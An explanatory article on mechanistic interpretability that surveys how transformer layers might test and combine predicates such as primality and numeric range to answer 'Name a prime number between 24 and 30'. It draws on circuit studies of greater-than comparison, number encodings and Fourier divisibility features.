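# How transformer layers might combine predicates such as "is prime" and "lies in this range" to choose an answer token

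## The question, an example query and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers, dozens of them in a large model, that alternate between two kinds. Attention layers copy information from one place in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each place separately. People often ask a model for something that meets several conditions at once, such as a word that begins with one letter and ends with another, or a prime number in a certain range. Each condition is a predicate, something true or false of any given item. If the model answers straight away without showing its working, any testing and combining of predicates must happen inside the layers, and the question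 is how the layers might do it.

### The running example

An example query is "Name a prime number between 24 and 30. Answer:". The only correct answer is 29, because 26 and 28 are even, 25 is 5 × 5 and 27 is 3 × 9. Including the endpoints would not change the answer, since neither 24 nor 30 is prime. Ending the prompt with "Answer:" makes it likely that the number comes next, rather than a sentence introducing it.

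A model that answers 27, which is in range but not prime, has probably applied the range but misjudged primality. An answer of 23, which is prime but out of range, suggests the opposite failure. Of the four composites in range, 27 is the hardest to exclude, because the last digit alone rules out 25, 26 and 28, whereas many primes end in 7. A model that tests primality only by checking that a number is odd and doesn't end in 5 has no basis for choosing between 27 and 29. Because the model scores every token, researchers can compare the scores of 23 and 27 even when the answer is correct.

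*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) defines a general form for requests of this type. A query is a set of pairs (C, V), where C is the piece of the prompt that states a condition and V is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if an answer meets the condition and 0 otherwise. An answer is correct only if every verifier returns 1. Here the verifier for "prime" returns 1 for 23 and 29 but 0 for 27, and the verifier for "between 24 and 30" returns 1 for 27 and 29 but 0 for 23, so only 29 is correct of these three. The verifiers are a way to mark answers, and the definition does not imply that the network contains anything like them.

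The same study is the closest published work to the prime query. It tested the Llama-2 models, and three of its ten datasets set two conditions each: books by a given author from given years, Nobel laureates from a given city, and words with a given first and last letter. The models did worse on the word queries when fewer words met both conditions, so they may also struggle with the prime query, which has exactly one solution. On single-condition questions about basketball players' birth years, the models were right more often when the final token attended more strongly to the player's name. On the two-condition queries, a simple classifier that took only such attention weights as input predicted correctness about as well as the model's own confidence did. These results are correlations, and they don't show what the later layers did with the information once it reached the final token.

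Tracing that would take a circuit study, which identifies the components and connections that produce a behaviour. No published study appears to have done this for the prime query. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists circuits that researchers have worked out for other tasks, including addition, "greater than" comparison and multiple-choice questions. Some of these tasks are parts of the prime query, so an account of the whole query has to be pieced together from studies of them, mostly in models smaller or older than the strongest of 2026.

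### From the prompt to the answer token

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, about a dozen in this case. Whether 29 is a single token depends on the model, and the analysis is simplest when it is. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined eight pretrained models that differ in how many numbers have their own token, and it also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens each. Some tokenizers split every number into single digits. The first answer token would then be "2", which all five numbers in the range share, and the model would choose among them at the next token.

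Each token then becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. If one leaves out the normalisation steps, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, do, the update at token position *i* in layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the running vector, *a* the output of the attention layer and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it and adds a result back, and the result stays there unless a later layer removes it. An early layer can therefore leave a trace of "prime" for a much later layer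 to use.

An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add an output to the stream. A head computes a query vector at the position it writes to, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns the scaled results into weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up information from the source positions, weighted by these values. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies. So one head at the final colon could read from "prime" and another from "30", and both could write to the colon's vector. But once the weights are fixed, a head only applies a linear transformation to the source vectors, so it can move and mix information, but any harder computation has to happen elsewhere.

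Information also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "prime" cannot reflect 24 or 30. The model can first combine the two complete predicates at the token "30", and they must have had their effect by the colon, whose vector yields the answer.

Unlike an attention layer, an MLP layer has no access to other positions, but it can compute something new from the information gathered at its own position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (one per neuron) and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinearity makes a logical "and" possible. For example, if "prime" and "in the upper twenties" each add 1 to a neuron's input and its threshold is 1.5, the neuron fires only when both are present.

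A single MLP layer is limited, however, by what *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the parallelogram constraint. A unit meant to detect that two numbers sum to 5 should respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. If the unit adds separate contributions from the two numbers, then 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together give it the same total input as the two correct pairs, so it must also respond to at least one of them. A general "sum is 5" detector therefore needs an intermediate step, which requires more depth.

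After the last layer, the model multiplies the colon's vector by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit *z*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, so is each logit (normalisation aside again):

$$z_{29} = w_{29}\cdot h^{0} + \sum_{l} \left( w_{29}\cdot a^{l} + w_{29}\cdot m^{l} \right)$$

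Each component thus raises or lowers the logit of each candidate, such as 29, 27 or 23, by some amount. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so if the logit of 29 is 3 higher than that of 27, 29 is *e*³, or about 20, times as probable. Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, as *Understanding LLMs* explains, while other strategies draw one at random according to the probabilities.

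Two papers give some evidence of how layers divide the work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) swapped neighbouring layers in a range of small open models, measured how much the output changed, and proposed that processing passes through four stages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) translated the intermediate vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the words they make the model more likely to produce. In roughly the first third of the layers, the translations were mostly noise. Later layers gave words for the state of the task, such as "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five, and only the last few layers gave the next token. If the prime query follows the same course, the predicates are most likely combined in the middle layers.

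All of this happens in one forward pass, a single run through the layers. If a model writes out its reasoning first, a remark such as "27 = 3 × 9" becomes part of the text, and later tokens can attend to it. A model that answers directly has no such text to use. *testing for parallel reasoning in llms* observes that the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a pass can contain. A pass can still contain several. For example, Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, working out the month six months after August, converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, all in one pass.

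### Candidates in the prompt and candidates in the weights

The running example does not include the number 29, but a second prompt lists it among the candidates: "The numbers are 23, 27, 29 and 33. Which is a prime between 24 and 30? Answer:". Here each candidate has its own position and vector. The layers can add facts about the number to that vector, and a head at the end of the prompt can attend to 29 and copy it to the output. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that list the candidates in Llama-70B, using predicates such as "is this a fruit?", and found "filter heads" whose query vectors encode the predicate.

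The original prompt does not contain 29, so the model cannot attend to it. Some component must instead use its weights to write a vector that points in the direction of 29's unembedding vector, given only words like "prime" and the two endpoints. Both prompts impose the same predicates and have the same answer, but the model could process them quite differently, so a result about lists may not apply to the open query.

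### Five possible accounts

The components described so far leave room for at least five ways of arriving at 29.

- In additive combination, "prime" raises the logits of 23, 29, 31 and the other primes, the range separately raises those of 25 to 29, and 29 comes out on top because it gains from both.
- A joint unit is a neuron or feature that responds only when two conditions hold together, for instance "prime" and "upper twenties", and that then promotes 29 directly.
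- Filtering by attention means that a head's query encodes the predicate and the head attends to whichever listed items satisfy it.
- With lookup, the model retrieves something it stored in training, such as the list of primes below 100 or the fact that 29 follows 23 in it, and tests nothing.
- A model could also propose a candidate and then test it, so that earlier layers bring up 27 and 29, say, and later layers suppress 27.

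These can coexist, even on a single prompt, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The closest match to the propose-and-test account comes from *In-Context Algebra* (2025), which studied a transformer completing equations from earlier examples. The transformer assembled one set of possible answers and a second set of answers to eliminate, which differs somewhat from checking a single proposed answer.

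### Four methods for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual kind, a linear probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a softmax. One could train a probe on the vectors of many number tokens to separate primes from composites. If it succeeded on numbers left out of its training data, the vectors would contain information that separates the two groups. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls it "a separate question" whether the model uses that information.

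Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an internal vector. It takes three runs. The first uses the clean prompt, which yields 29. The second uses the prompt "Name a square number between 24 and 30. Answer:", which changes only "prime" to "square" and has the single answer 25. In the third, the researcher runs the "square" prompt again but replaces one internal vector with its counterpart from the "prime" run. If the output moves from 25 towards 29, that vector carried the predicate in a form that later layers use. Rai and colleagues describe patching in this direction as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, at least partly. They recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' logits, because a component that raises both logits equally does not help the model choose between the answers.

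Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher removes or neutralises it and checks what the model can no longer do. If 27 overtakes 29 while 23 stays low, the component mattered for primality and not for the range. Replacing a head's output with zero or an average may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre and so resembles none of them. This matters for numbers because Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B represents them on circles. Using the activation from another real prompt avoids the problem. An ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that a component is idle, since other components may compensate for its loss. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty when they patched single filter heads, and went on to patch whole sets.

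An attribution graph is meant to show the whole computation behind a model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLP layers, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and then draw each active feature as a node and each direct influence as an edge. They tried this on the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completed with "DAG". In the graph, paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote that word's initial and converge on features that promote "DAG". When they suppressed features in the original model, the effects mostly matched the graph.

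The word "National" had hardly any influence in that graph. The researchers guess that it acts by steering attention, but the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what a head moved but not why the head read from that position. This is a serious gap for the prime query, since "prime" might also act partly by steering attention. The substitute may also split up a computation differently from the model it stands in for. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* raised this possibility after trying attribution graphs on the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small.

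## How a model tests whether a number lies in a range

A number lies between 24 and 30 if it is greater than 24 and less than 30, so a model could test for the range by making two comparisons. It can compare numbers only if its vectors carry some information about how large the numbers are, and studies of open models differ on the form this information takes.

### How vectors encode the size of a number

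Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to recover each number from the vector at its last digit. Because the numbers span a wide range, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number. Their predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better, so size seems to lie roughly along one direction. When the researchers pushed Mistral-7B's vectors in layers 14 to 19 along a similar direction for the model's answer, the answer it wrote was larger 73% of the time.

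However, in every layer, fewer than half of the probes' predictions came within 1% of the true number. Telling two-digit numbers apart takes less precision than that, since 29 and 30 differ by about 3%, but a code this noisy could still cause mistakes at the edges of a range.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store the digits separately. They trained probes to map each digit *d* to a point on a circle,

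$$\text{circle}_{10}(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

so that 9 sits next to 0. From the vectors of Llama 3 8B, these probes recovered all the digits of a number correctly 91% of the time, and from those of Mistral 7B 92%. A circular probe for the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. The result for Llama is the more surprising of the two, because its tokenizer gives every number from 0 to 999 a single token and so never shows the model the separate digits.

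They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model's error rate was 6% when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If it were comparing noisy estimates of size, it should have made most of its mistakes on numbers a few units apart and almost none on numbers hundreds apart.

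The causal evidence for the digit circles is weaker. Levy and Geva changed one digit of a number by 5 by flipping the model's vector to the opposite side of that digit's circle, then asked the model to add 0 to the number. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. They acknowledge that models may also represent the same number in other ways.

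One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments fits the digit view. They asked Mistral-7B for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the vector at the digit 7 with the vector at the same position from a run on 9999. The answer rose from 6912 to 6932, as if 5678 had become 5698, even though a probe at that position can recover the value of all the digits up to that point. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which may contribute to this result.

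Later work suggests that both codes exist side by side. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the later half of the layers, the distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms much better than the plain difference, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, which would explain why linear probes work. Size accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits for 8 to 15%. The second figure doesn't count against the circles, because it measures how many digits a number has, not their values. Cacioli also found that pushing vectors along the size direction changed the model's comparisons mainly in early layers, and hardly at all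 in the later layers, where the spacing was clearest.

Other results also show that probes can mislead. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an almost perfect linear readout of log-size from Mistral-7B, across decimal and scientific notation, but attributes the close fit to probes that had overfitted to very specific prompt formats. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the shapes that probes find during two-digit addition and multiplication, and attributed 81% of them to a related quantity rather than the one the probe was meant to detect. A probe for size might likewise be detecting digits, or a probe for digits might be detecting size. Finding out which code a model uses to compare numbers therefore requires studying the comparison itself.

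### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a comparison through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a two-digit number above 32. As in the open prime query, the prompt doesn't contain the valid answers. The model's score was the total probability it gave to later years minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier years. The average score was 81.7%, out of a maximum of 100%.

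To find the responsible components, the experiment used path patching, which changes the start year to 01 for some components while the others still receive the true year. A component that normally makes every year above 32 more likely will then do the same for every year above 1, including many wrong answers, and the score falls. Path patching can also restrict the change to one route through the network, such as from one MLP layer straight to the output.

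The circuit begins with seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 (counting layers and heads from 0): heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6, head 10 in layer 7, heads 8 and 11 in layer 8, and head 1 in layer 9. At the last token, these heads attend to the 32 and copy it to that position. Their output promotes the token "32" above every other token in the vocabulary, so on their own they would push the model to repeat the start year.

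The MLP layers use this copy of the start year to favor later years. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32. Layer 11 also raises the logits of later years, but only for about the first 50 years after the start. Layer 8 acts mainly through later MLP layers. When the researchers substituted 01 on its direct route to the output, the score fell by 14%, and when they substituted it on the routes through later MLP layers, the score fell by 39%. For layer 10, the direct route mattered more, with a fall of 56% compared with 16% for the indirect routes. For layer 9, the two mattered about equally.

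Layer 10 makes the comparison by combining the outputs of several neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of support across the candidate years, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. The correct pattern has a cutoff that moves with the start year, so no single neuron can produce it. The ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons together produce a rough cutoff in the right place, and adding more neurons sharpens it.

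Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by giving it the true start year and giving the rest of the model 01. The score was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the original. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient.

It is less clear how the MLP layers use the start year. Their input vectors are arranged in order of the year, which looks like a code for size, but removing the dimensions that show this order had little effect. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. The researchers think the MLP layers may simply hold a memorised table of which years come after which.

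The circuit also works on some other prompts, such as one about a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", but GPT-2 small fails on two others. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it should predict a number below 32, but it used the same circuit and predicted a higher one. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it should predict a number above 32, but it always repeated 32, using different heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small thus has a mechanism that could test "greater than 24", but nothing comparable for "less than 30".

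### Replications and larger models

In Goodfire's attribution graph for the same task in GPT-2 small, the features for the start year 1711 look more like a patchwork than a clean threshold. One promotes years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years between 6 and 14, and it promotes years from about 10 to 30 while suppressing later ones. A third responds only to 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Goodfire chose these features from a single prompt, so other start years may well have their own sets of features. Many narrow features could still add up to a good comparison, as the neurons in layer 10 do.

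Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for comparison circuits in six newer models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and all six models answered at least 98% correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The "yes" and "no" prompts were separated in a plot of the vectors leaving that layer, but not in a plot of the vectors entering it. Adding or subtracting a head's main output direction shifted the answer towards "no" or "yes". The other Qwen models had one or two heads with a similar role. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the vectors already separated the two answers before the strongest head's layer, and no small group of heads stood out.

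Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal themselves. But the signal would also look new at a position if a head had copied it there from an earlier token. The results in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) make copying more likely. The study found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given prompts ending "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" with varying numbers, compares the numbers at the second number's position, in layers 14 and 15. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Bhardia and colleagues tested, the strongest head is in layer 18, so it may only be copying a finished result to the end of the prompt. The two studies used different prompts, and nobody seems to have checked this directly.

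The mechanism that Hindupur and colleagues describe has three steps. First, a single head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two add up to

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert them to amounts, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions. Every pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and a line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane, and some compare the numbers only within those regions. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a value that, across the whole plane, is positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise.

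The vectors for numbers in this model also form curves, but replacing only the component along a straight direction was enough to change the answer, so the model relies largely on a linear code in this task. It computes which position holds the larger number, not the number itself. When the researchers copied internal vectors from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the vectors encoded the answer as "the first one".

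This experiment is weaker evidence about the digit code than it may seem, because each pair of two-digit numbers had different first digits, so comparing those alone would always have given the right answer. For the prime query, the pairs include 29 and 30 but not 23 and 24 or 27 and 24, where the comparison depends on the second digit.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) offers some further evidence that models compute differences. It examined how Qwen3-4B-Base compares two lengths given in different units. The researchers could steer the model's answers more reliably by changing two separate differences, one between the numbers and one between the sizes of the units, than by changing the lengths' values on a common scale.

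### Matching two counts with attention

In the studies so far, attention brings the numbers together and an MLP layer then compares them, or at least plausibly does. Attention can also do part of the comparing. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). They gave it text with line breaks at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict where the next line break falls, the model needs the number of characters so far in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word.

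The vectors encode the character count as a position on a twisting curve that occupies about six dimensions, and the line width has a similar curve. A set of attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compares the two. A head's query comes from the current count, and its keys from the earlier line breaks, which carry the width. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a width slightly larger than itself.

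A simplified version with circles shows why the rotation matters. Suppose that a count *i* sits at angle ω*i* and a width *k* at angle ω*k*, and that the head turns the counts forward by ωε. The match between query and key is then

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain in the line, whatever the width. If the model stored both quantities along a single line instead, the match would be proportional to *i* × *k*. That product simply grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. Hindupur and colleagues' linear code avoids this problem, because there the model adds the two numbers' vectors and leaves the comparison to the MLP neurons.

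The first boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output alone is ambiguous. But the model has several such heads, often about three in the same layer, each with a different offset. The first one's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve on which the different numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced, so later layers get an estimate that no single head provides. When the researchers replaced this estimate with one for a different number, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

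The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, as Qwen does with its two numbers, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to test only the word it is about to write, rather than lowering the probability of every word that is too long. GPT-2 small, by contrast, favored all the later years at once. A range test could take either form, and an open query like the prime one doesn't determine which.

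T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same character counts in open models. Linear probes explained about 85% of the variation in the count in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, but only 36% in GPT-2. Model size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-410m predicted line breaks far better than the larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech did not test the boundary heads, so the evidence for the rotation step still comes from one study of one closed model.

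### Building a range from two thresholds

Two comparisons are enough to define the range. Let *H*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. For a lower bound *a* and an upper bound *b*,

$$r(n) = H(n - a) + H(b - n) - 1$$

is 1 when *n* lies strictly between the bounds and 0 when it doesn't. With *a* = 24 and *b* = 30, it gives the following values. The last column replaces each sharp step with a gradual one, as explained below.

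| *n* | Above 24? | Below 30? | *r*(*n*) | *r*(*n*) with gradual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The formula only adds, even though a number in the range must be both above 24 and below 30. This works because a number too small for the range is still below 30 and one too large is still above 24, so every number meets at least one condition. Two separate circuits could therefore each raise the logits of the numbers that meet their own bound. Numbers in the range would get support from both circuits, and all others from exactly one. The condition "prime" doesn't combine with the range as easily, because a number such as 33 is neither prime nor in the range.

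If the model already has a particular candidate in mind, or the prompt lists one, a single MLP layer could do the whole test. It would need the candidate and both bounds in a linear code at the same position. Writing ReLU(*x*) for a neuron that outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, four neurons are enough for whole numbers:

$$r(n) = \text{ReLU}(n-a) - \text{ReLU}(n-a-1) - \text{ReLU}(n-b+1) + \text{ReLU}(n-b)$$

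For 29 this gives 5 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for 31 it gives 7 − 6 − 2 + 1 = 0. The same four neurons would work for any other pair of bounds. This shows that the test is easy for a transformer to represent, but not that any model learns it in this form.

A learned threshold is also unlikely to be perfectly sharp. The last column of the table replaces *H* with the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), centred on 24.5 for the lower bound and 29.5 for the upper. The steepness is arbitrary, but any gradual curve of this kind gives 29 less support than 27, because 29 is closer to an edge of the range. The range test would then slightly favour 27, the wrong answer, and the primality test would have to favour 29 by a larger amount.

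A model that works with digits could instead test whether a whole number lies between 24 and 30 by checking for a tens digit of 2 and a units digit above 4. On Levy and Geva's circle, the digits 5 to 9 fill one half, so a single straight line separates them from 0 to 4. This method works because 30 is a round number, and it would not work for "between 17 and 23". Errors in judging size should sometimes produce 23 or 31, while an error in reading the tens digit might produce 59. The units digit also helps rule out some composites, so the same digit code could contribute to testing both range and primality.

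No published study appears to have traced a range test in which both bounds come from the prompt. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) includes a task that asks which of several intervals a number belongs to, but it measures only whether the answers are correct. The circuit studies show comparisons with one reference number. Some components respond to a band with two edges. Examples are Goodfire's feature for years from about 10 to 30, the boundary heads in Claude, and some neurons in arithmetic circuits. But training fixed the width of each band, and a second number in the prompt can't change it.

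Hindupur and colleagues' work on comparing three numbers comes closest to a range test. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct computes the largest of three numbers, attention heads copy the first two to the position of the third, where the representations of all three are added together along separate directions. MLP neurons then test whether the third number is the largest. A model could combine a candidate and its two bounds in the same way, but the neurons would have to check that the candidate is above the lower bound and below the upper one, instead of above both.

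## How a model could tell that a number is prime

Of the five whole numbers between 24 and 30, only 29 is prime, so the model must choose it to answer correctly. It could do this from memory, if training has taught it which numbers are prime, or by checking whether each candidate is divisible by a smaller prime. Researchers have studied divisibility and the vectors that represent numbers much more than primality, so the evidence for both methods is mostly indirect.

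### A stored list of primes

Only 25 primes lie below 100, and lists of them are common in text. If every number has its own token, a model can memorize which ones are prime without doing any arithmetic. An early MLP layer could add a "prime" direction to the vector at the token "29" but not at "27". In the open query, which lists no candidates, the word "prime" would instead have to raise the logits of all the primes. Both methods need little storage, since even the 2,262 primes below 20,000 are few compared with the billions of parameters in a current model.

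Models may also learn primality better from lists than from prose. *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (2021) compared vectors for integers learned from mathematical sequences, such as the primes, with vectors learned from English text. The vectors from sequences did substantially better on numerical reasoning tasks. A language model's training text is likely to contain both, so the model could learn from lists that 29 is prime even if ordinary sentences about 29 rarely mention it.

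### A sieve built from remainders

Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A model therefore only has to check divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 to test the numbers between 24 and 30, and by 2, 3, 5 and 7 to test all numbers below 100. The checks for 2 and 5 are the easiest, because they depend only on the last digit. The table shows the results of each set of checks for the numbers from 2 to 99.

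| Divisors checked | Numbers that pass | Primes among them | Composites that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 39 | 23 | 16, including 27 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 25 | 22 | 49, 77 and 91 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 21 | 21 | none |

Separating 27 from 29 requires the check for divisibility by 3. Each prime divides itself, so the sieve wrongly rejects 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is why the number of primes falls from row to row. A model would have to store these four as exceptions. It could also combine divisibility checks with memorisation, for instance by checking the last digit and memorising the 16 composites that pass.

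A probe trained to detect primality could score well using little more than the last digit. A probe that calls a number prime whenever its last digit passes the checks for 2 and 5 correctly classifies 80 of the 98 numbers from 2 to 99, or 82%. If it also uses divisibility by 3, its accuracy rises to 94%. A fair test would therefore use only numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Even a probe that passed this test would not show whether the model uses a memorized list of primes or a sieve, since both could produce the same "prime" direction in the vector.

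### Remainders as waves

A vector can encode remainders as periodic features, also called Fourier features. A feature with period *T* is a component of a number's vector that repeats every *T* numbers, such as cos(2π*n*/*T*). This cosine and the matching sine together place the numbers on a circle, where numbers with the same remainder after division by *T* share a point. Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit is the case *T* = 10.

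A single wave is enough to test divisibility by 3:

$$D_3(n) = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi n/3)}{3}$$

For 27, the angle is exactly nine full turns, so the cosine is 1 and the result is (1 + 2)/3 = 1. For 29, the angle is nine turns and two thirds of another, so the cosine is −1/2 and the result is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. Every other number that isn't a multiple of 3 also gives 0. The test for 2 is (1 + cos π*n*)/2, and for any odd prime *p* it is

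$$D_p(n) = \frac{1}{p}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{p}\right)$$

so that 5 takes two waves and 7 takes three.

If a candidate's vector contains all of these waves, one neuron can complete the sieve:

$$s(n) = \text{ReLU}\big(1 - D_2(n) - D_3(n) - D_5(n)\big)$$

The result is 1 for 29 and 0 for 25, 26, 27 and 28. The formula is correct for every number from 6 to 48, and with *D*₇ added it is correct from 8 to 120.

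When the candidates are not in the prompt, the model could use the same waves in the unembedding vectors. The word "prime" would lead some layer to write a vector that lowers each number's logit by an amount proportional to *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₅. The logit for 29 would not change, while the logit for 27 would fall by one unit and the logit for 30, which is divisible by all three primes, would fall by three. This version needs no neuron to combine the checks, but it requires the unembedding vectors to contain a wave for each divisor.

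Checking for divisibility by 3 is harder if the vectors contain only the separate digits. A number is a multiple of 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so the answer depends on both digits together, and the parallelogram constraint from circuit tracing applies. If a neuron adds one contribution from the tens digit and another from the units digit, 27 and 39 together give it the same total input as 29 and 37, because both pairs contain the tens digits 2 and 3 and the units digits 7 and 9. A neuron that fires for both multiples of 3 must therefore also fire for at least one of the two primes. Several neurons together could do the check, but a model that already has a period-3 wave would not need them.

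### Which periods appear in trained models

*Convergent Evolution* examined the number embeddings of a wide range of systems. An embedding is the vector a token has before the first layer. The researchers applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 to measure how strongly they repeat at each period.

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The peaks even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

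A peak does not guarantee that a later layer can read off the remainder. The study proves that if the embeddings have no power at period *T* or its harmonics, the average vector is the same for every remainder and no linear probe can beat guessing. But even when the power at period *T* is arbitrarily large, the best linear probe can still do hardly better than guessing.

The claim about zero power is slightly too strong, because a probe that doesn't rely on averages can still partly separate two groups with the same average. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 sit at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut at 0 correctly classifies four of the six numbers as even or odd. The claim about large power holds, and it is the one that matters for reading a Fourier plot.

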